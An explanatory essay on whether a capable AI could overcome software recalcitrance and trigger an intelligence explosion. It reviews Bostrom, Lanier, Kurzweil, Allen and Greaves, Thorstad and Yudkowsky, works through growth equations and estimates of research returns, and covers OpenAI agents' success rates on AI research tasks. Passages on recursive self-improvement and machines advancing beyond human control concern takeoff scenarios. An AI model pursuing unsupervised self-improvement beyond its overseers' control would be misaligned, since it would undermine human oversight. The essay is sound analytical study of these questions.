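# Whether a capable AI could outpace software recalcitrance through modular design, automated testing and new paradigms

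## What software recalcitrance is, and the four replies to it

Recalcitrance is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for how hard it is to make a system more intelligent. He used it in *Superintelligence* (2014) to discuss how fast machines might improve once they reach roughly human ability. Software recalcitrance is the part of that difficulty that comes from programs rather than chips or electricity.

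The term "recalcitrance" belongs to a debate that goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work would also beat them at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an intelligence explosion. The underlying loop, in which an improved artificial intelligence (AI) system becomes better at making the next improvement, is now called recursive self-improvement.

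A sceptic can grant that the loop exists and still doubt the explosion, because each round of improvement may be harder than the one before. Programs tend to become harder to improve as they grow larger and more refined. Defenders of a rapid takeoff have four replies. A capable AI could do AI research itself, improve one part of a system at a time without changing the rest, and use automatic checks to catch its mistakes. It might also find a simpler design that avoids much of the accumulated difficulty.

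### Bostrom's relation

Bostrom put the two sides of the debate into one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Learning to type is a fair model of recalcitrance. The rate of change is how many words per minute a learner gains each month. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving, weighted by its quality, so an hour with a good teacher counts for more than an hour of careless practice. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further gain takes. A beginner who practises ten hours a month and needs one hour for each extra word per minute gains ten words per minute that month. A year later, each extra word per minute takes five hours, so the same ten hours add only two. Keeping the old pace would take fifty hours of practice a month.

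Typing faster does not give a typist more hours of practice, but an AI that becomes better at programming and research may well supply more, or better, effort towards the next improvement. Research effort, the top of the fraction, can therefore grow because of earlier gains. The difficulty of the next improvement, the bottom of the fraction, can grow too. An AI outpaces recalcitrance, and progress speeds up, when effort grows faster than difficulty.

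Bostrom's relation is closer to a definition than to a law of nature. It defines recalcitrance as the ratio of measured effort to measured progress, and there is no agreed unit for measuring intelligence beyond the human range. We therefore need evidence about software to learn whether it is recalcitrant, because we can't derive that from the formula.

### What there is to improve in an AI system

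Some of that evidence is older than today's AI systems, such as the large language models behind current chatbots and coding assistants. To build one of these models, programmers write code that fixes its architecture (which computations it performs and how they are connected) and the procedure for training it. During the training run, many chips process huge amounts of text and practice tasks for weeks or months, and the procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model after each batch. Nobody writes these numbers, called weights, by hand or can read them as one reads a program, and there are often hundreds of billions of them. Engineers then put a scaffold around the finished model, an ordinary program that gives it instructions, memory and tools such as a web browser.

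An improvement can be made at any of these points. A programmer can change a scaffold in an afternoon, while testing whether a change to the architecture helps usually takes a new training run. Unlike the code and the scaffold, the weights are not software in the traditional sense, so arguments about hand-written programs do not automatically apply to them.

### The case from brittle programs

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, made an early case for recalcitrance in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He was answering people who expected Moore's law to produce superhuman machines by about 2020. He described Moore's law as computation getting about twice as fast for a given cost every year and a half. Software, he complained, had not kept up. Ten years earlier, his laptop had needed about an hour to index its files for searching. His new laptop was far faster in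 every respect but had to run all night to do the same job.

He traced part of this to mathematics. Doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work. For example, a program that compares every file with every other makes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 files and about two million for 2,000. He traced another part to hard disks, whose capacity had grown faster than that of the connections that carried data to and from them, so data had to wait.

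Lanier attributed the rest to what he called brittleness. "Software breaks before it bends," he wrote. One wrong character can stop a program from running, whereas a bridge with one short bolt will normally stand. As a program grows, legacy code (code left over from earlier years and other purposes) tends to dominate it, and programmers spend more time on small incompatibilities between pieces that different people wrote in different settings. Planning ahead to spare future programmers trouble is slow and expensive, so people under time pressure take shortcuts that make the program more brittle. Lanier thought that such failings might appear even in code that humans didn't write. This is a problem for anyone who expects AI programmers to avoid them, because an AI rewarded for finishing quickly has the same reason to take shortcuts.

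Lanier did not claim to know whether software is unwieldy only because of human error or because of something intrinsic to it. He called this the most important question about humanity's future, if predictions of machine takeover were at all credible. He offered only what he called metaphorical support for the intrinsic view. If species are a kind of program, then nature has a software crisis too, because evolution is still not generally fast, even with sexual reproduction. This may be because searching the variations of a very complex system for ones that work takes a long time. Germs are an exception, since they evolve resistance to antibiotics quickly, but Lanier suspected that whatever changes fast cannot change very much.

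He saw no evidence that faster hardware would outpace these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements," which is a narrower conclusion than his tone suggests. This is a good objection to relying on Moore's law alone, but a much weaker one to the view that AI systems will supply those achievements.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, one of Lanier's targets, replied in *One Half of an Argument* (2001) that complex software need not be brittle, and he pointed to the programs that land airliners and monitor patients in intensive care. These examples refute the claim that large programs must break down. But they provide little evidence about how quickly software can be improved, because engineers make such programs reliable through long certification and infrequent changes, and a self-improving AI would have to change often.

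Kurzweil also cited the progress of speech recognition software. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words that took three hours to train, and in 2001, $50 bought one with 100,000 words that took five minutes. He estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year. Over twelve years, software productivity would grow by a factor of 4 and hardware price-performance by about 4,000, so by his own estimate much of Lanier's contrast holds, though software does improve. He based the estimate on his experience as a developer. He wrote that teams of three or four people now did in a few months what a dozen or more had needed at least a year to do 25 years before. That is roughly a twelvefold gain, reasonably close to the eighteenfold gain that doubling every six years would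 give, considering that he was working from memory. But a small team starting a new product with modern tools has little old code to deal with, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast anyone can improve a large existing program.

In his work on pattern recognition, Kurzweil used neural networks and other methods that organize themselves in response to data. His more lasting argument was that such methods can add complexity to a system without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic. This holds at least in part for today's models, where a tiny change to a few weights usually shifts the output a little and does not halt the model. So Lanier's argument applies most directly to the code and the scaffold, and only loosely to the weights.

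Luu's *Against essential and accidental complexity* summarizes and disputes the computer scientist Fred Brooks's argument, in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, that better tools can make programmers only so much more productive. Brooks divided the difficulty of programming into an essential part, working out what the program must do, and an accidental part, which comes from clumsy languages and tools. He argued that better technology can reduce only the accidental part. If at least half of the difficulty is essential, as Brooks claimed, then all future tools together can at most double a programmer's productivity. For example, a ten-hour job with five essential hours will always take at least five.

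The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the assumed half and on a person doing the essential thinking at human speed. An AI that could work out what a program must do could take on the part of the work that Brooks put out of reach, and his limit would no longer apply to it. His essay cannot settle whether AI can do that work well enough.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published a different objection in *MIT Technology Review*. Their essay, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, disputed Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity" around 2045, when machine intelligence would advance beyond human control or comprehension. They agreed with Lanier that faster hardware would not be enough and that someone would have to write smarter programs, but they were worried about the science those programs would need.

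According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. A detailed understanding by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science. Allen and Greaves thought the way science progresses works against this, because researchers need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories as they go deeper into a natural system. They called this the complexity brake.

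The brain was their main example. A computer's memory consists of vast numbers of identical transistors in regular rows, whereas evolution has shaped each structure in the brain separately, so what a researcher learns about one circuit may not transfer to the next. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they wrote that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more." Kling thought the same was true of cancer and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that the world had looked hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it. Another answered that Newton had exposed complexity that nobody had known was there. These are only two blog comments, but they illustrate the disagreement over whether a better theory removes difficulty or uncovers more.

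Allen and Greaves also argued, in a passage included in the argument map *Existential risk from AI*, that progress in understanding the brain is irregular, with sudden insights between long stretches of laboratory work, and that important conceptual advances do not arrive when people predict them. This conflicts with Kurzweil's 2001 argument that every technology follows an S-shaped curve, slow, then fast, then flat, and that growth continues because a new paradigm takes over as the old one runs out. Computing had already gone from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits. In his account, approaching a limit increases the pressure to find a successor. Allen and Greaves could accept this history and still deny that pressure reliably produces a new paradigm.

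Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*. He complained that Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, the 2005 book whose title Allen's essay parodied. He had also long held that the brain's basic design is far more compact than its finished wiring suggests.

Later events count against one part of the Allen and Greaves essay, the claim that nobody could write the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Companies built large language models without that understanding, and these systems now write programs and prove theorems. This doesn't refute the general form of the brake, because AI research is also a science and may also require more work for each new result as the easier results run out.

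The writer Ramez Naam tried to put numbers on that possibility. In passages quoted by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, Naam argued that doubling a mind's intelligence probably more than doubles the difficulty of creating it. The difficulty might grow with the square or cube of the intelligence, or exponentially. If it grows with the square, he calculated, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. A designer with twice the ability reaches a level about 1.41 times as high (the square root of 2), and 1.41 is roughly 70% of 2.

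The calculation is flawed because it sets the scale so that a team of ability 1 can design a mind of ability 1, although Naam's imagined team had already built a mind of ability 2. On a corrected scale, the AI's successor has an ability of 2.83, which is better than its designer. The next has 3.36, and the series levels off at 4, so a weaker version of Naam's conclusion still holds. But even this version assumes that each generation has the same time and equipment and inherits no knowledge from the one before, whereas real researchers inherit a great deal.

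### Two kinds of difficulty

Lanier was describing maintenance difficulty, while Allen, Greaves and Naam were describing discovery difficulty. Maintenance difficulty remains even when engineers have a correct idea for improving their system, because the system's size, old code and interacting parts make it hard to build the idea in without breaking something. Discovery difficulty is the work of finding such an idea in the first place, which grows as good ideas become scarcer.

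The difficulty of finding a software improvement can be almost unrelated to the difficulty of implementing it. An airline that wants its decades-old booking system to accept longer passenger names knows exactly what it wants, but may still need months to make the change. The residual connection, which made very deep neural networks practical in 2015, adds a layer's input to its output. This takes about one line of code, but the field had worked on neural networks for decades before researchers showed what it could do.

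Modular design and automated testing mainly address maintenance difficulty. Engineers can change one module, or part, of a system without changing the rest, as long as its interface (the agreed way other parts use it) stays the same, and good tests catch mistakes before they spread. Neither supplies the idea for a better learning method. AI research labour and new paradigms mainly address discovery difficulty. These roles overlap somewhat. An AI researcher can also clean up old code, a new paradigm may let engineers abandon a tangled program, and automated tests can sort good ideas from bad ones once someone has proposed them.

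By Brooks's arithmetic, if maintenance took half of the effort in AI development, an AI that eliminated it would double the pace once. After that, the difficulty of making new discoveries would limit the pace.

### An early answer and its fallback

A few months before Allen and Greaves wrote, the AI researchers Loosemore and Ben Goertzel answered the objection from software in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011). They worked through a list of possible bottlenecks, including software complexity, that the futurist Anders Sandberg had posted to an email discussion group. They assumed a human-level AI that understands its own design well enough to work in an AI laboratory, and argued about what it would do next. They did not address whether anyone could build it.

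They answered directly that an AI could handle programs in ways that a human brain cannot. It might connect straight to an interpreter, which runs code instruction by instruction, and to formal verification systems, which check by machine a proof that a program meets its specification. If an AI understood its own software as well as a person could, it would therefore be able to improve it well beyond what people had managed. Elsewhere in the essay they sketched two of the other replies. Once one AI was an expert in some field, its owners could copy it any number of times to get a community of experts, and the copies could work in parallel because much of the research splits into separate pieces.

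This was a reasonable answer to Lanier. It fits today's systems less well, because most of a language model's abilities lie in its weights, and nobody has written a specification of intelligent behaviour to verify those weights against. Understanding its own design would be much harder for an AI than reading its own training code.

Loosemore and Goertzel added a fallback to this answer. If software stayed too hard to improve, the AI could move to faster hardware instead. A thousandfold increase in clock speed would still meet their definition of an explosion, which included anything that made discoveries at 100 to 1,000 times the human rate.

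That may be enough for their thesis, but in Bostrom's terms, faster hardware raises optimization power without lowering recalcitrance. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster can put a thousand times the effort into its own software, but if the next improvement is a thousand times harder, it will take as long as the last one. To keep accelerating this way, the AI would need repeated hardware speedups, and making chips requires factories and physical experiments, some of which faster thinking may not speed up. The two authors discussed this problem themselves and gave the growing of silicon crystals as an example. They also distinguished faster thinking from deeper thinking, and acknowledged that depth is probably harder to increase and may have limits that nobody understands. Software recalcitrance is largely a question of depth, so the fallback doesn't resolve it.

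### The argument in steps

Put together, the four replies make an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Effort rises with capability. A more capable AI contributes more, and better, work to AI research.
2. Modules contain difficulty. An AI can improve one part of a system without having to rework the others, so the cost of a change need not grow with the size of the whole.
3. Verifiers remove errors cheaply. A verifier is any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a scored benchmark, and it lets an AI try many changes and keep the good ones.
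4. Simpler designs reset complexity. A new architecture or paradigm can discard much of the difficulty that the old one had built up.
5. Therefore research effort outgrows the difficulty of the next improvement, and progress speeds up.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises as stated. Each premise gives only the direction of a change, either more effort or less difficulty, while the conclusion compares how fast effort and difficulty grow. All four premises could be true of an AI whose progress was slowing because each year its research effort doubled but the next improvement became three times as hard.

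## The condition for progress to speed up

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the growth of effort and difficulty with a numerical example. An AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of its software, so the same chips can then run two such researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, two researchers need three months for the second, and four researchers need four and a half months for the third. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling.

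Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half. The first three doublings then take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

### The growth equation

Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research in the economy as a whole:

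dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, or how much useful work a given amount of computing produces, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and L is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.7, doubling them multiplies the rate by only about 1.6, for example because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvement gets harder as efficiency rises. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth that the same effort produces, and if β is 2, it cuts that growth to a quarter. Maintenance difficulty and discovery difficulty both make β larger.

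Suppose that AI systems do all the research and the hardware stays fixed. Twice the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. If we put A in place of L (choosing units that make the constant 1) and divide both sides by A, we get the percentage growth rate:

(1/A) · dA/dt = A^(λ−β)

The right-hand side rises with A only if λ is larger than β, so progress speeds up only if r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

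This r is the returns to research effort, the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. The two definitions agree because, if effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency in the equation eventually grows at r times that rate.

Each doubling after the first takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If β = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, then λ = 1.2 gives a factor of about 0.87, and the next two doublings take about 10.4 and 9.1 months. With λ = 0.7, the factor is about 1.23, and the next two doublings take about 14.8 and 18.2 months.

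In the first case the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into less than eight years. No real system can do that, so the equation must stop holding at some point. In the second case progress slows only in percentage terms. Efficiency goes from 1 to 2 in the first year, from 2 to 4 in the next 14.8 months and from 4 to 8 in the 18.2 months after that, so the average gain per year still rises from 1 to 1.6 and then 2.6. "Speeding up" here means that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

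The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but the gap between λ and β determines by how much. Forethought also considers r = 0.7, but its figures imply λ = 1 and β of about 1.43, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last instead of 23%. The 2026 paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives an example above the threshold, with a gap of 0.39 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months the growth rate is more than ten times its starting value.

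The starting speed matters too. If the first doubling takes one month, then even with r = 0.7 Forethought's model gives roughly a thirtyfold improvement in a bit under a year. An AI could therefore fail to outpace recalcitrance and still change a great deal before its progress became slow.

A one-off gain, such as doubling the pace of progress by eliminating maintenance work, does not change r. To raise r, modular design and automated testing would have to change how the effort needed for improvements grows as the system gets better, which is a demanding requirement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the same distinction, defining a software intelligence explosion as requiring a growth rate that keeps rising and excluding a temporary rise.

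### Benthall's objection

Bostrom's relation, which divides effort by recalcitrance, fits this equation if λ is 1 and recalcitrance is A^(β−1). Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) considers an AI that works on its own intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant (β = 1), the AI grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence (β = 2), effort and recalcitrance rise together, and the AI grows linearly, gaining about the same amount every year. A gain of 10 a year is a 10% improvement at level 100 but only 5% at level 200. Benthall thought that recalcitrance might well rise as the easy improvements ran out.

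Benthall counted exponential growth as an explosion, but exponential growth only means that r is 1. When λ is 1, doublings get shorter only if recalcitrance, the work needed for one more unit of intelligence, falls. This can happen even if each doubling takes more work than the last, because each doubling also adds more units. In Forethought's fast example, each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last but adds twice as much efficiency, so the work per unit falls.

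Benthall also argued more specifically that an AI cannot become much better at prediction by improving its algorithms alone. He modelled prediction as Bayesian reasoning, in which a system starts with some expectations and revises them by the rules of probability as data arrive. The system can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting expectations without data. To improve further, it needs better data, which it depends on the outside world to provide.

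Early readers replied that a limit matters only if it is close. They argued that perfect calculation may be so far above human ability that an AI could improve enormously before reaching it, and that Benthall had not shown that recalcitrance rises steeply in the range that matters. They added that much of reasoning well is finding good approximations when data and memory are scarce, which better algorithms can improve, and that an AI with internet access would have more data than it could process. These replies are good, and Benthall did not call his argument decisive, but they give no reason to assume that recalcitrance stays constant.

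### Estimates of r from human research

The published estimates of r are based on research done by people. The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought did this for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, so r was about 4. Forethought warned that this figure is especially uncertain, since jobs and degrees are only a crude measure of work on algorithms.

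Better data exist for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each update improves its play. The research institute Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts r for chess at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is just over one standard error away, so the chess data can't establish whether r is above or below 1.

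For four other fields, Epoch had only the average rate of efficiency growth and the number of people publishing relevant work. Forethought lists Epoch's central estimates as above 1 in all four, but none is statistically distinguishable from 1.

| Field | Central estimate of r | What the efficiency figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Strength of play, converted into computing time |
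| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 | Efficiency of the solving program |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Computing needed for training |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 1.6 | Data needed for learning |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 3.5 | Efficiency of the solving program |

A single growth figure is not enough to test whether the equation fits a field, so Epoch AI gave more weight to chess. For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. The vision and reinforcement learning figures also do not measure the cost of running AI researchers, which the condition for speeding up depends on. A model that is cheaper to train or learns from less data may cost just as much to run.

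Still, returns look higher in software than in other research. Epoch cites an estimate of about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, and got about 0.25 when it repeated the analysis.

Forethought adjusted the software figures upwards. Combining better training methods with other improvements, such as better scaffolds, might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which efficiency measures largely miss, might raise it by another factor of two. Forethought's best guess was therefore about 1 to 4. It then lowered this to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power for their experiments. These adjustments are judgements, not measurements, and the final range includes values both below and above 1.

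Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added estimates for language models. When they measured effort by the number of papers on language processing, their central estimate of r was above 1 and higher than in vision or reinforcement learning. But this count leaves out useful work from other fields, such as residual connections, which came to language models from computer vision.

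Their other measure of effort combined OpenAI's staff with its spending on computing from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending about 3.7-fold, while the software efficiency of language models grew about threefold. If spending on computing gets two-thirds of the weight, effort grew slightly faster than efficiency, so r is about 0.96. This measure ignores academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true r may be higher. However, if extra AI researchers can only partly make up for a fixed supply of computing power, their model cuts all these estimates to a third, which puts them all below 1.

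### How far the estimates reach

Applying these numbers to AI researchers means extrapolating far beyond the data. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones wrote his equation for an economy in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas the number of AI researchers might grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also places no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

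It also counts researchers without accounting for their ability. Endless copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely hold a conversation, would contribute little to AI research, while one much better researcher might do what no number of ordinary ones could. Ho and Whitfill therefore can't say whether accounting for ability would raise or lower r.

Even a correct estimate of r might not stay correct for long. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or about 20 to 53 doublings, before reaching its limits. Epoch's vision record covers about 13 doublings, one about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what fixed hardware can do. It sees no reason to expect that limit to be just above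 human ability, since humans are only the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects progress to stop immediately, though r could fall below 1 long before it reaches zero.

### Thorstad and Yudkowsky on growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests mostly on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not justified. He criticizes, among others, a fast scenario of Bostrom's in which a system becomes easier to improve in proportion to its intelligence. This corresponds to β = 0 in the growth equation, so the same effort always produces the same percentage gain. Intelligence in this scenario grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

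Bostrom reached this by assuming that computer systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that effort was far from constant. From 1971 to 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by putting in much more money and labour.

He is right that this rules out β = 0 for chips, but it doesn't put r below 1. If transistor counts double every two years, they double about 21 times over that period, while an eighteenfold increase in effort is about four doublings. That makes r about 5, in line with the estimates Forethought quotes of about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for graphics chips. Good ideas can get much harder to find even when r is well above 1.

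Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to the quantities engineers measure, such as computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. This is a strong objection to the idea that a system with a thousand times the computing power is a thousand times as intelligent. It is a weaker objection to the growth equation, because efficient software can also run more AI researchers of the same ability, and λ determines how much more work they can do.

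A third objection is that bottlenecks limit how much progress can speed up. If a tenth of a process cannot be sped up, the whole can become at most ten times as fast, by the same arithmetic as Brooks's limit. The growth equation does not show this limit because it treats research effort as a single quantity.

Thorstad does not think it is enough to show that r is above 1 today. Defenders must show that rapid growth would continue over many orders of magnitude. A 1960 model had world population growing faster than exponentially and reaching infinity by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad rejects an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers for the same reason. Chalmers compared what Alan Turing could design with what an average person could, to support the idea that better designers make proportionately better machines. But Turing worked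 at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his success is weak evidence about later rounds of self-improvement.

It is reasonable to demand this of anyone who predicts vastly superhuman machines, but predicting a smaller acceleration requires less evidence. Thorstad himself concedes that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge.

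Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) argued for high returns in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He compared the further improvement an AI gets from reinvesting each improvement in its own intelligence to the number of new neutrons each neutron produces in a nuclear reactor. If that number is below one, the reaction dies out. It is not the same as r, because a steady value slightly above one gives only exponential growth.

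He acknowledged a sceptical argument much like Thorstad's, that many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. He offered human evolution as a counterexample. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the difficulty of building better minds doesn't seem to have risen steeply. Human civilization has also grown without anyone being able to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to make such changes to itself.

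Yudkowsky called his version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified." The argument is evidence against a steep rise in difficulty between apes and humans, but it provides no direct evidence about minds above the human level. Natural selection also works so differently from engineering that difficulty may rise at a different rate for software. The reinvestment argument is a reason to think L might rise with A, but it leaves β unknown.

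The length of each round also matters, as the reactor comparison shows. The neutron count in the first reactor doubled every two minutes because some of the neutrons it needed emerged late. If they had all emerged immediately, with the same multiplication, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Training runs that take months could slow AI development in a similar way. Forethought answers that researchers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could make a run three times shorter and still leave a tenfold gain for a larger model. If every run can be somewhat shorter than the last, training time delays an explosion without preventing it, but nobody knows whether runs can keep getting shorter while the models keep getting better.

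Yudkowsky wanted both sides to write down their return curves and say which historical observations would prove them wrong. Defenders would have to show that r stays above 1 for many doublings on fixed hardware when AI systems do the research. Sceptics would have to show that r is below 1, or that a limit or bottleneck lies close to human ability. Showing that ideas get harder to find would not be enough, because that can happen whether or not progress speeds up. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves its software. But testing whether the improvements still work in the largest models would take a training run that only a few companies can afford.

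## AI that works on AI

The condition for progress to speed up assumed that AI systems do all the research and that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Both assumptions could fail. An AI might be poor at research, or it might be very good at some of the work while people do the rest at their old speed.

Whether progress speeds up depends on how much research effort rises as AI becomes more efficient. Suppose research effort is L = A^φ, where φ (phi) is roughly the percentage by which effort rises when efficiency rises by 1%. The growth rate then becomes A^(φλ−β), and progress speeds up only if φ times r is greater than 1. If φ is 1, this is the old condition, r > 1. If φ is 0.5, doubling efficiency raises effort by only 41%, and r has to be above 2, the top of Forethought's range for fixed hardware. If φ is 0, better AI adds nothing to research, and no value of r is high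 enough. The claim that a capable AI adds effort in proportion to its ability means that φ is close to 1.

### Copies, speed and shared knowledge

Educating each researcher takes more than twenty years. A company trains a model once, at great expense, and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Every copy starts with all the knowledge of the original, and when engineers improve the model, they can replace all the copies at once. The copies also write code much faster than people type and can run around the clock. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies, which is where a φ of 1 comes from. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, notes that in some economic models, automating AI research this way compresses many years of progress into months.

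Several things could keep φ lower. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them working on a problem accomplish less than a hundred different people of the same ability. In the growth equation, this makes λ smaller. The copies also run on chips that researchers could have used for experiments. And as long as people have to assign the work and check it, the number of people limits how many copies are useful.

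A more basic objection is that being made of software doesn't give an AI a special talent for AI research. People are made of cells, but most know very little biology. A language model can't look at its own weights and see how they work. It learned about neural networks mainly from the same papers and textbooks that people read.

AI models are good at programming because companies train them to be, not because they are software themselves. Code is plentiful, a computer can check much of it automatically, and customers pay for it. A large part of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments, so the same training produces models that can help with research. Being software does let an AI test a change on a copy of itself and go back to the old version if the change fails, which can't be done with a human brain. But it doesn't give the AI the expertise to design the change. That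 expertise depends on what its makers could train it for, so it may have gaps in the parts of research where results are hard to score.

### OpenAI's agents on OpenAI's own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 18 November, has the best public figures on how often coding agents complete AI researchers' tasks by themselves. An agent is a model in a scaffold that lets it work through a task over many steps without a person guiding each one. By the paper's estimate, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, the agents still completed fewer than half the tasks in either group.

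The rates vary widely with the type of work. The table below adds figures from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* and a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rows for communication, analysis and infrastructure cover broad categories, while the other rows cover specific tasks.

| Type of work | Estimated success rate |
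|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments in which models train or take tests | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Agents do well at reading and reporting but badly at building software that other work depends on. The bottom row matters most for the growth equation because improving the code that runs trained models is one of the most direct ways to fit more AI researchers onto the same chips. In October, agents still failed at three out of four such tasks.

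OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from a change in which tasks its researchers delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks from the bottom row. If a researcher gives them equal numbers of each, the average success rate is 52%. If she learns from experience and gives them monitoring tasks four times out of five, the average rises to 68%, although the agents are no better than before. The bias can also go the other way, since people who trust their agents more may give them harder work. Without a fixed set of tasks, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the doubling comes from a gain in ability.

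A success rate of 46% also saves less than 46% of the time, because somebody has to find out which attempts failed. TechRadar reports that work which looks complete can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. At the October success rate, the person always spends half an hour checking and then has to do the task in 54% of cases. That averages about 2.1 hours, which makes the work 1.4 times as fast. At the March rate, the average is 2.8 hours and the gain is only 7%. A modest increase in reliability can therefore turn a negligible time saving into a substantial one, and faster checking would help as much as better agents.

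OpenAI's researchers behave as if the agents were useful. According to the same Russian article, agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day in October, up from 0.5 earlier in the year. More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day, up from $1,500 in September. Most of the increase in agent effort probably came from buying more agent time. The growth equation with fixed hardware counts only the effort that better software makes possible, so these figures are not an estimate of φ.

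An agent's day of work is also worth less than a researcher's. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents are as good as ten without, each is worth about 1.7 people. If agents were as good as colleagues, a person with 5.7 agent-days of help would be worth nearly seven. The staff were giving opinions about a hypothetical trade, but their answer implies a far lower figure. They also still credited people with most of the key ideas behind recent models.

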